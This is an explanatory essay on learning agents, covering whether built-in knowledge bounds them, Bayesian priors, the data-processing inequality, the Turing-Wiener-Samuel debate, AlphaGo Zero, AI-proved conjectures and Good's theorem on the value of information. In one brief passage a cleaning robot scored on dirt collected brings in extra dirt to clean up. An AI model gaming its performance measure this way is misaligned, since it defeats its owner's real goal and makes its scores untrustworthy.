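# Information Gathering, Exploration and Learning in Autonomous Agents, and Whether Built-in Knowledge Can Bound Them

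## Agents, built-in knowledge and autonomy

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that receives percepts from an environment and acts on it. A percept is what the agent's sensors pick up at a given moment, such as a camera image, a keystroke or a temperature. People, robots, trading programs and thermostats are all agents under this definition.

Every artificial agent starts with built-in knowledge, which is everything its designer supplies before the agent's own experience begins, including starting beliefs. Many agents then gather information, which means acting in order to change what they will later perceive. They often do this by exploring, which means trying actions whose results are uncertain and giving up some immediate reward to do so. They also learn, so that past percepts change what they do next. Such an agent may come to know and do things that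 its designer never put in, which can suggest a stronger claim, that built-in knowledge cannot bound an agent that learns. This claim has at least three meanings, and distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

### Histories, policies and environments

Much of that vocabulary comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), treats the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. A clock, for example, can be treated as a very simple agent that has no percepts and only moves its hands.

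An agent's history is the full record of its actions and percepts so far. Its policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every history it might have. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) give a formal version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. At each time step the agent picks an action a, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation o and a reward r between 0 and 1. If h is the history up to that point, a policy is a probability distribution π(a | h) over the next action, and an environment is a probability distribution ν(o, r | h, a) over the next percept. The environment need not be a physical place. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 when it correctly labels the number of the current time step "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise.

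A policy in this sense is a fixed function of the agent's history. As the agent learns, the history that goes into the policy changes, but the policy doesn't. Cohen and colleagues point out that one fixed function can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and quite differently on longer ones.

In principle, one could write any policy as a table with a row for every history. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would have about 35 to the power of 100 rows, which is far too many to write out. But a short program can replace an enormous table. Their example is the square-root key on a calculator, where a few lines of code that repeatedly improve a guess replace an endless list of numbers and their roots.

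The last term is the performance measure, the standard by which someone outside the agent scores the outcome. Choosing one is harder than it looks. If an owner who wants a clean floor scores a cleaning robot by how much dirt it picks up, the robot can score well by bringing in more dirt and cleaning that up.

### Rational, but not all-knowing

A rational agent does the right thing, but Russell and Norvig do not require it to be omniscient, that is, to know the actual outcome of each action. In their example, a man sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées. There is no traffic and he has nothing else to do, so he starts to cross, and a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner at 33,000 feet kills him. An omniscient agent would have stayed on the pavement. The man was still rational, because crossing an empty street nearly always goes well and nothing he had perceived suggested that a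 door would fall. Radar that detected falling doors would have helped him live longer, but it would not have made him more rational.

So rationality concerns expected success, and what is rational at any moment depends on the performance measure, the percepts so far, the available actions and what the agent knows about its environment. They therefore define an ideal rational agent as one that always takes the action it can expect to score best, given the evidence of its percepts so far and "whatever built-in knowledge the agent has".

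Under the definition, an agent that steps into a busy road without looking is not acting rationally, even though its percepts include no truck and so seem to justify crossing. Russell and Norvig give two reasons. First, an agent that knows anything about busy roads knows that crossing blind is risky, even when it has seen no particular truck. Second, looking was one of the available actions, and an agent that picks the action with the best expected result would have looked first, since looking makes the crossing go better. No separate rule in favour of curiosity is needed. But the argument depends on the agent already knowing something about roads, because otherwise it would have had no reason to expect looking to help.

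The same policy can be rational or irrational depending on the scoring, the world and what the designer told the agent about that world. The third edition's version of *Intelligent Agents* illustrates this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If its square is dirty it sucks, and otherwise it moves to the other square. It earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, it knows the layout, and clean squares stay clean. No policy has a higher expected score under these conditions. If the machine loses a point for each move, the same policy becomes irrational, because the machine keeps moving between two clean squares. If squares can get dirty again, it ought to check them from time to time. If it does not know the layout, it has to explore.

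### Autonomy, the clock and the dung beetle

Russell and Norvig illustrate the built-in part of their definition with a clock that travels with its owner from California to Australia. The clock should turn itself back six hours. An ordinary clock doesn't, but nobody blames it, because it has no way to perceive the trip. If the manufacturer somehow knew of the trip in advance and built in a mechanism to move the hands at the right moment, the clock would succeed, but the intelligence would seem to belong to the manufacturer.

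The pre-set clock lacks autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, which is the extent to which an agent's own experience, rather than built-in knowledge, determines its behaviour. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, uses the more common sense, in which an autonomous agent acts in the world without human intervention. The clock runs for years without anyone touching it, so it is autonomous only in this second sense, while a program that learns constantly under close human supervision may have a great deal of autonomy in the first. Only Russell and Norvig's sense matters for the question of what built-in knowledge can bound.

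Their case for autonomy is mostly an engineering one. An agent that relies on built-in assumptions works only where those assumptions hold. Their example is the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest without it. Evolution built in the assumption that the beetle will still have the ball when it reaches the nest, and the beetle never checks. *Designing Agents*, also by Poole and Mackworth, describes a car-painting robot with the same limitation. The robot senses that a part is in position and runs through its fixed movements. It would not detect that a part was of a different sort, and would have no way to handle it if it did.

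An agent with no built-in knowledge and no experience could only act at random, and in many environments it would not survive long. Animals are born with enough reflexes to keep them alive while they learn, and Russell and Norvig think designers should similarly give machines some built-in knowledge to start with.

On their account, an agent running on a complete lookup table has no autonomy, because the best actions were all worked out beforehand. Yet such a table has a row for every possible percept sequence, so the agent's actions depend on its experience at every step, and a big enough table could reproduce a learning agent's behaviour exactly. Autonomy therefore depends not only on the policy but also on whether the designer worked out the right actions in advance or the agent worked them out as the percepts came in.

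### What the later editions changed, and the trouble with the wasp

The first edition covers information gathering in a sentence or two at the end of the road example. By the third edition, the passage uses the term "information gathering" and adds exploration as a second example, illustrated by a vacuum cleaner in an unfamiliar place. It no longer includes the Australian clock example. A rational agent must now also learn as much as it can from what it perceives, and it should be autonomous, because learning makes up for built-in knowledge that is partial or wrong.

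The ending of the passage also changed. The 1995 version ended by saying that a truly autonomous agent should succeed in a wide variety of environments, given time to adapt. The third edition goes further and says that, after enough experience, a rational agent's behaviour can become "effectively independent of its prior knowledge". The fourth edition's *Intelligent Agents* keeps that sentence, but also adds built-in knowledge to its account of what an agent's choices can depend on, alongside everything the agent has perceived so far. The two statements are compatible only if the dependence on built-in knowledge fades with experience.

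Both later editions add the example of the sphex wasp to that of the beetle. The female sphex drags a paralysed caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check that all is well, comes out and pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of repetitions. The textbook concludes that the sphex cannot learn that her innate plan is failing.

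The evidence for this is poor. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the anecdote to its origin and found that the results had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, moved one wasp's cricket forty times and got the same response each time. But he also tested wasps of the same species from another colony, and after two or three rounds one of them seized the cricket and took it straight in. Her neighbours eventually did the same, some sooner and some later. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related species and saw their wasp abandon the routine after four to seven removals. A popular biology book of 1931 reported Fabre's forty trials and the Peckhams' result in a single paragraph. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer turned science writer, retold the story in 1963 but left out the Peckhams. Philosophers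 and cognitive scientists took the story from him, above all Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the adjective "sphexish".

In 1985 Jane Brockmann published the most careful test that Keijzer describes. She moved the prey of each of 31 wasps to up to fifteen different spots around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop and drew the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. The story is therefore not an invention, but a test that stops at fifteen cannot show that those twelve wasps would have gone on forever. In another species, earlier observers had seen wasps escape after as many as twenty rounds. The repetition may also serve a purpose. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that easily gets stuck in the nest, and some wasps go inside to turn round.

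Keijzer concludes that the familiar story is misleadingly one-sided, and it is hard to disagree. He suspects that it survives partly because it suits both people who think insects are mere mechanisms, unlike us, and people who think we are mechanisms too. The textbook's general point holds without the wasp, since the painting robot illustrates it just as well. But the sphex is a bad example of an animal that cannot learn from failure, and the fourth edition printed it again some years after Keijzer's paper.

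### Starting beliefs and how evidence changes them

To ask whether built-in knowledge can fade, one needs a way to say how much of it is left. Probability provides one. An agent's prior is the probability that it gives to a hypothesis before taking some piece of evidence into account, and its posterior is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

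Here H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over the hypothesis being true and being false.

Suppose the travelling clock has a light sensor instead of a manufacturer who knew about the trip in advance. The prior probability that its owner has taken it to Australia is 1%. One day the clock reads eleven in the morning and the room is dark. In Australia, where it would be five, assume the probability of darkness is 90%. At home it is 10%, since the owner sometimes leaves the curtains closed. The probability that the clock is in Australia and the room is dark is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the probability that the clock is at home and the room is dark is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The posterior probability that the clock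 is in Australia is therefore 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%.

One dark morning is weak evidence for an unlikely trip, but each day's posterior becomes the next day's prior. If the curtains on different days are independent, a second dark morning raises the probability to 45% and a third to 88%.

If a second manufacturer had started an identical clock at 10% instead of 1%, its estimates over the same three mornings would be 50%, 90% and about 99%. The two clocks' estimates would start a factor of ten apart but end at 88% and 99%, and more dark mornings would bring them closer still. Experience usually takes over from built-in belief in this way, but there are exceptions. The clearest is a prior of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise.

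### Three meanings of "cannot bound"

The claim that built-in knowledge cannot bound a learning agent may mean that the designer cannot foresee all of the agent's behaviour. The agent's policy has an output for every history, but the designer does not know which history will occur. Even if the designer knew the history, there might be no quicker way to find the output than to run the program. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned to play checkers, argued in 1960 over how much follows from this unpredictability.

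The claim can also be that the agent comes to know things its designer did not. Designers often want this. Poole and Mackworth remark in the second edition of *Artificial Intelligence* that designers frequently have no good model of the agent and its surroundings, so the agent has to work from data, including its own past experience. In *Designing Agents*, they write that a truly flexible agent "will know much more about the particulars of a situation than the designer". A robot that has worked out which corner of a stranger's kitchen gets dirty on Fridays, for example, knows a particular that nobody gave it. Poole and Mackworth use "knowledge" for any fairly stable information that an agent holds, without requiring, as philosophers usually do, that it be true and justified.

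A third version of the claim is that starting beliefs make no difference after enough experience. The sentence stating it appears in the third edition but not in the first. This version is the most ambitious of the three and also the most hedged, since behaviour only "can" become "effectively" independent of prior knowledge after "sufficient" experience. The two clocks illustrate what this would look like.

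Each of these three claims can hold where another fails, so an argument that establishes one may not establish the other two. People confuse them, perhaps because a good learner seems to satisfy all three. A robot that picks its moves by rolling dice does things no designer could foresee, but it has learned nothing. A thermostat that logs the temperature of a house its designer never visited records facts the designer doesn't know, but does nothing the designer didn't expect. And the manufacturers of the two clocks could have worked out in advance what each clock would conclude from any sequence of dark and light mornings, even though the difference between the clocks' starting beliefs almost disappears.

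## Can a machine know more than was put into it?

Since the 1840s people have argued that a computing machine can only give back what someone has put into it, and the argument has lasted because part of it is true. If all of it is true, an artificial agent can never learn anything its designer did not know, however much it explores.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

People usually quote Ada Lovelace on this question. In her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, she wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The mathematician Alan Turing answered her a century later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He pointed out in a footnote that her sentence about orders does not contain the word "only", which the popular version adds. He also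 thought that the Engine could do more than she had reason to claim. It was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns.

Turing then considers a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his calculations in a hurried and slipshod way. A critic could say that such surprises only show Turing's carelessness, but he also challenged the common assumption that when a mind receives a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it". If that were true, working out consequences would achieve nothing, and a machine that did so would never tell anyone anything new. Turing called the assumption useful in many circumstances, but false.

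Later in the paper he proposed a machine that learns. He estimated that sixty programmers might write a program for an adult mind in fifty years of steady work, if none of that work had to be discarded. He thought it would be quicker to write a program for a child's mind and teach it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he expected the machine's teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it.

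Turing saw that a learning machine might seem paradoxical, because learning appears to change the machine's rules, yet those rules already describe how it will react to every possible history. He answered that these rules stay fixed, as a policy does, and that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States.

### Wiener and Samuel

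Norbert Wiener attacked the popular view more directly in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines already "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", which can make them both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine's behaviour, but the machine may work so much faster than they do that they understand it too late for that to be useful. His main evidence was a checkers program that, after some hours of play, could beat the man who wrote it.

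That man, Arthur Samuel of IBM, disagreed. His reply appeared in September 1960 in *Science*, which had also printed Wiener's article. In a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in" unless it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or think that the human will is an illusion.

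Good (1962) recalled hearing at one symposium after another that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. He added that computers went wrong very often in those days, but never did anything intelligent when that happened.

Samuel (1959) had reported a year earlier, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, that a computer could learn to play better than the person who programmed it. So he and Wiener agreed about what the machine could do, but they disagreed about whether it could ever have purposes other than its programmer's, and about how reassuring it would be if it could not. Wiener had the better case on the second point. He describes a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory's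 purpose came entirely from a person, but that person would never have chosen the result.

### Two mistakes in the argument

As an argument about knowledge, the popular view runs roughly like this:

1. Unless it malfunctions, what a machine does follows from its program and its input.
2. The designer put the program in.
3. So whatever comes out of the machine is something that the designer put in.
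4. Designers cannot put in knowledge that they do not have.
5. So no knowledge can come out of a machine that its designer did not have.

The argument starts with a program and an input, but its conclusion leaves out the input. An agent's input is its history. The designer fixes the rule that leads from histories to actions, but the histories come from the world. For example, a thermostat can log the temperature of a house its designer never visited. The saying that a machine can know only what was put into it still holds if the weather counts as having "put in" the temperature, but then it no longer limits the machine to what its designer knew.

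The phrase "put in" also changes its meaning during the argument. In the conclusion that the designer put in whatever comes out, it can only mean that the designer's work determined the output. In the claim that designers cannot put in knowledge they lack, it means that they must have had the output in mind. Anyone who writes "the ten-thousandth prime number" has picked out exactly one number, 104,729, but very few would know which number it was.

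An agent can therefore get past its designer by perceiving things or by working things out.

### Why computation alone cannot reveal the outside world

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, gives an exact version of what is true in the old saying. It measures how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

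The sum runs over all pairs of values of X and Y. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to specify the outcome of a fair coin toss. The result is zero if X and Y are independent, and it is never negative.

Now suppose that a machine computes Z from Y alone, perhaps also rolling dice that have nothing to do with X. The data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

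In words, processing data can lose information about where the data came from, but it cannot add any. The proof is short. One can split the information that Y and Z together carry about X in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The vertical bar means "given that one already has". Since the machine computed Z from Y, anyone who has Y learns nothing more about X from Z, and I(X; Z | Y) is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot be larger than I(X; Y).

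For an agent, let W be the state of the outside world, B the built-in knowledge and Z whatever the agent ends up computing. If the agent has no percepts, then I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; B). In this sense Samuel's sentence is a theorem, and it holds for any program, however long it runs. But if the agent also has a history H, the limit becomes

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; B) + I(W; H | B)

The added term is the information about the world that the agent's history provides beyond its built-in knowledge. The history includes the agent's actions, but the agent computes those from what it already has, so the new information comes from its percepts.

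Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup and the designer has not looked. A program without sensors can do no better than guess, however long it runs. If it has a sensor that reports the correct side 90% of the time, one reading supplies about 0.53 bits, and two independent readings together supply about 0.74 bits. No analysis of those two readings can extract more than that about the coin, but a third reading can provide more.

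Turing had noticed a limit of this kind in teaching. If a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, he wrote, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments. He thought that a child who had to learn a poem by Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would take many blows before learning it. His child machine would therefore also need other channels of communication.

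### Working out what nobody had worked out

The data-processing inequality does not cover everything we ordinarily call learning. The ten-thousandth prime follows from the definition of a prime, so its probability of being 104,729 is 1, and its mutual information with anything else is zero. By this measure, a program that finds it has added nothing. Information theory rests on the assumption Turing criticised, that anyone who has a set of facts already has all their consequences. This assumption is harmless in the study of telephone lines, but it would be a mistake to apply it to a designer, who has limited time and paper for working out consequences.

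In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) accepts that a computer does, in a sense, only what it is told to do. He explains that this matters less than it seems to, because people can program a machine to search for a solution to a problem they do not know how to solve. This works best when an answer is easier to check than to find. Most people could confirm in a few seconds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but would need much longer to find those two factors from the product.

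Even a short program can be hard to predict. On the Manchester computer, Turing set up a program that used only 1,000 units of storage. When someone entered a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel's program shows what this kind of search can achieve with simple components. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it reached. Then it worked backwards, assuming that its opponent would always pick the move that was worst for the machine. The score was a weighted sum of features such as mobility and control of the centre. The version that learned by generalising used 16 features at a time from a list of 38, plus a separate term for being ahead in pieces.

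The program learned by changing the weights. After each move it compared the score it had given to an earlier position with the score it now got by looking further ahead. If the new score was higher, it raised the weights of features that had counted in favour of the position and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. Samuel had the program play against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during each game, while Beta kept its weights fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost a few games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from weights that had stopped improving.

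Samuel reports that in the first test of 28 games, the program played extremely poorly for the first seven. By the third set of seven, some fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. After all 28 games, the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

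Samuel says his program needed 8 or 10 hours of play to overtake him. Wiener's article gives 10 to 20 hours, and his book *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, gives "a day or so". Samuel's figure is preferable because he ran the machine, though the difference matters little. The book also mentions that Samuel was no expert to begin with and could beat the program again after some instruction and practice.

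The program had a more famous success in 1962, when it won a game against Robert Nealey, a strong player who praised its endgame as perfect. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, by the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, rejects most of what Nealey wrote. It is safer to consider Samuel's program a good amateur than a master.

When the program played against itself, it chose both sides' moves, so it took in nothing about the outside world. Everything it learned about checkers in those games was already implied by the rules, and the program worked it out by computation. Another version learned by rote, storing some 53,000 positions with their scores. It played many people, including masters, and followed games from books, so part of what it stored came from other players. Samuel had also chosen its weights by testing which ones agreed best with the masters' moves. The obituary *Arthur Samuel*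 notes how useful checkers players' many volumes of annotated games were to him.

Samuel had still put a good deal into the program. He wrote the list of features, because he had no satisfactory way of getting the program to invent its own. He also fixed the sign of the term for being ahead in pieces. With the sign reversed, he explained, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at that. Wiener accepted that all the machine's unexpected intelligence was, in one sense, built in. But he denied that Samuel had foreseen all the habits it would develop, since Samuel would then have had no difficulty beating it. Samuel's difficulty does not show this, because a player can know exactly how an opponent thinks and still lose if the opponent looks further ahead. The improvement over 28 games is better evidence that the learning itself had produced something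 new.

### AlphaGo Zero

Samuel supplied the list of features, so most of the knowledge may have been his. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built to play the board game Go, had no such list. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random play, with the rules but no human games. For each move, a neural network identified promising continuations and estimated who would win, and a search used this output to look ahead. Training then adjusted the network to match the moves the search chose and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

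After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. During training, it rediscovered many standard human sequences and found others that people did not use. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners meet early, surprisingly late.

All of this came from computation. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games, which predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero beat that network within a day of training. One would expect both results from the data-processing inequality. The rules of Go determine which moves are good, but not the habits of professional players. A machine can therefore in principle work out good moves from the rules alone, but AlphaGo Zero could predict professionals' moves only as far as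 professionals also tend to find good ones.

DeepMind's researchers supplied the rules, the definition of winning, the search and the design of the network, which suited a square board. Samuel could point this out, and a learner always needs something of the kind. But it would be very strange to conclude that the researchers knew how to play Go better than Lee Sedol.

### Two proofs from late 2026

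AI has now settled some mathematical problems that people had tried for decades to solve. These results are harder to dismiss than success in a board game, which a sceptic might call a small and artificial world.

One of them is the invariant subspace problem. Bounded linear operators are well-behaved rules for transforming the vectors in a space, and the problem is whether every such operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (*Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, December 2026) describes a five-page paper by Anthropic's model Claude that proves the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

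The other is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. It implies that for yes-or-no questions, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running one of Anthropic's unreleased models, found a proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. This fits Wiener's concession that people may eventually understand a machine's work. The case also shows that a person can state a question precisely without knowing the answer.

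Computation was decisive in both cases, since no observation of the outside world could have changed either answer. But percepts of a sort mattered too, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics that the engineers who train them may never have read. So these systems began with knowledge from thousands of people outside the company, then drew consequences from it that none of those people had drawn.

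Samuel could reply that people posed both problems, wrote the mathematics that the models learned from and decided what counts as a proof. He could also say that the results were "put in", in the sense that axioms contain all of their theorems, but then human mathematicians never produce anything new either. Turing had asked who could be certain that his own original work was not just the growth of a seed that his teachers had planted. Samuel tried to avoid this difficulty by appealing to the human will, but having a will does not give anyone extra information about the world, and the data-processing inequality applies to brains as well as machines.

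Samuel kept to his view of purposes for the rest of his career. In comments on an early paper of Wiener's, he endorsed its conclusion that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from any independent will, and he called Wiener's later worries almost paranoid (Samuel, 1981). Yet he also wrote there that computers were already doing, or would soon do, many tasks that people had once thought only humans could do. The success of his checkers program had never embarrassed him, because he denied that a machine could have purposes of its own, and it could beat its author at checkers without having any.

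## Gathering information as an action, and what information is worth

Turning a camera, asking a question or reading a forecast takes time or effort that an agent could spend on something else. Russell and Norvig's pedestrian had good reason to look before crossing, but an agent needs to know how much it can expect to gain from a particular look to decide whether it is worth the time or effort.

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after learning something instead of before. It is measured in the same units as the outcomes, such as money or reward, rather than in bits. A reading of a coin hidden under a cup may supply half a bit, but it has no value if nothing depends on the coin. The same information can be worth a lot in one decision and nothing in another.

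### A decision about the weather

Pettigrew (2024) gives a simple example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. An agent knows that the weather outside is sunny, windy or rainy, and thinks all three equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 units whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 if it is sunny, 6 if it is windy and 1 if it is rainy.

If the agent decides now, going out is worth (14 + 6 + 1) / 3 = 7 on average, so it stays in and gets 8.

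Suppose the agent can first learn whether it is raining. One time in three it is, and the agent stays in for 8. Two times in three it isn't. Sun and wind are then equally likely, so going out is worth (14 + 6) / 2 = 10, and the agent goes out. Before it looks, the agent can therefore expect ⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 10 = 9.33, so learning whether it is raining is worth 9.33 − 8 = 1.33.

If it can learn the weather exactly, it goes out only in the sun and expects (14 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 10. Exact knowledge is worth 2, and no forecast could be worth more in this decision.

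Suppose it is windy. The agent correctly learns that there is no rain, so it goes out and gets 6. If it had not looked, it would have stayed in and got 8, so true information has left it worse off by 2. In the sun the same information would have gained it 6, and in the rain looking would have made no difference. The average of 6, −2 and 0 is the 1.33 from before. The value of information is always an expectation, because even true information can mislead.

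### Good's theorem

Under certain conditions, the losses an agent should expect from looking cannot outweigh the gains. Philosophers usually call this result Good's theorem, after a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its own evidence.

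Others had reached this result before him. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) discusses a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. In one of her examples, a playing card lies face down, and the probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But if its back is marked, and only a fifth of marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, the probability is 1/5. Hosiasson asked why we prefer the second figure, and answered that someone who makes a series of bets can expect to gain at least as much with more information as with less. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had sketched a similar proof in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages unpublished in his lifetime. The statistician Leonard Savage published his own version in 1954.

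The proof takes only a few lines. Let e stand for a possible result of looking, P(e) for its probability and U(a | e) for the expected utility of action a given that result, where utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. An agent that decides now has to pick one action for all the results together:

value of deciding now = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a | e)

An agent that looks first can pick a different action for each result:

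value of looking first = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a | e)

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two formulas differ only in the order of two operations, adding up and picking the best. Let a* be the best action for an agent that decides now. Whatever result e the agent gets from looking, a* is still available, so the best action given e is worth at least U(a* | e). This holds for every e, so it also holds on average, and looking first is worth at least as much as deciding now. Looking first is worth strictly more if some possible result would make another action better than a*.

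The weather example shows the same thing in numbers:

| | No rain (probability ⅔) | Rain (probability ⅓) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Go out | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Better of the two | 10 | 8 | 9.33 |

An agent that decides now takes the larger of the two averages, 8 and 7. If it looks first, it can take the larger number in each column, and the average of those numbers is never less than the larger of the two original averages.

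Information is worthless if it cannot change the decision. If going out in the sun were worth only 9, an agent that learned there was no rain would expect (9 + 6) / 2 = 7.5 from going out, and would stay in anyway. It would gain nothing, even though it learned as much about the weather as in the earlier example.

The proof relies on these premises:

- Looking is free.
- The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility.
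- It updates its beliefs by conditioning, which means applying Bayes' rule to what it has learned, and it knows beforehand that it will do so.
- What it learns is true, and the possible results form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them holds in any possible state of the world.
- Looking does not itself change the outcomes.

Skyrms gives a case where even the seemingly obvious premise about updating fails. Ulysses expects that hearing the sirens will make him stop believing the rocks are dangerous. He doesn't regard that change of mind as learning, so he sensibly arranges not to act on it. The other premises are more controversial.

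### When looking changes the outcome

Skyrms illustrates the last premise with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Abbott repeatedly asks whether it is still dry, and Costello assures him that it is. When the time comes to light it, Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago to check, so his test has already used up the match.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds the example of someone who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out who the murderer is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so it is better to choose without finding out. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, prefer to say that such information isn't free, since it changes what the outcomes are worth. The choice of description matters little, because either way the agent should include the damage done by the information in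 its calculation.

A more serious problem arises when other agents respond to what an agent knows. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a game devised by the economist Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two states, and neither player knows which. The second player has a safe move and two risky ones, each of which pays off in only one of the states. Without knowing the state, the second player does best to play safe, so the first player can make a cooperative move and both get 2. If the second player learns the state, and the first player knows this has happened, the second player will pick whichever risky move pays off. That would leave a cooperative first player with nothing, so the first player makes a defensive move, and the second player gets at most 1.5. The second player would therefore do better to refuse the information, even if it were free. Learning the state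 secretly would do no harm, because the loss comes entirely from the first player's reaction.

Looking can also be correlated with the outcome without causing it. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box. According to evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the action that would be the best news, so it should take only the opaque box. Skyrms considers a version in which the agent can look inside the opaque box first and the predictor has allowed for this. After looking, the agent would take both boxes whatever it saw, because the contents would no longer be in doubt. Looking is therefore a sign that the opaque box is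 empty, so an evidential decision theorist will refuse to look even when looking is free.

Skyrms argues that the theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would bring about. Schwarz doubts this and offers a counterexample. A reliable predictor has guessed whether an agent will look out of the window to see if it is raining. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in a black box. If not, she put $2 in a white box. The agent thinks both equally likely and can take one box. Before deciding whether to look, it expects that if it doesn't, it will take the white box, which it currently values at $1. If it does look, it will become confident that the predictor expected this and take the black box, which it currently values at 50 cents. Under causal decision theory, it should therefore not look, even though looking takes no effort and the rain has nothing to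 do with the boxes.

Predictors like these are far-fetched, but Osborne's game requires only a rival who knows what the agent has found out. This premise can therefore easily fail for an agent that trades or negotiates.

### The unmarked clock

The next counterexample involves only one agent. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, take it from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who had used it for other purposes. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. The agent can see where the hand is to within one position. If it points at 53, the agent learns from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, with each equally likely.

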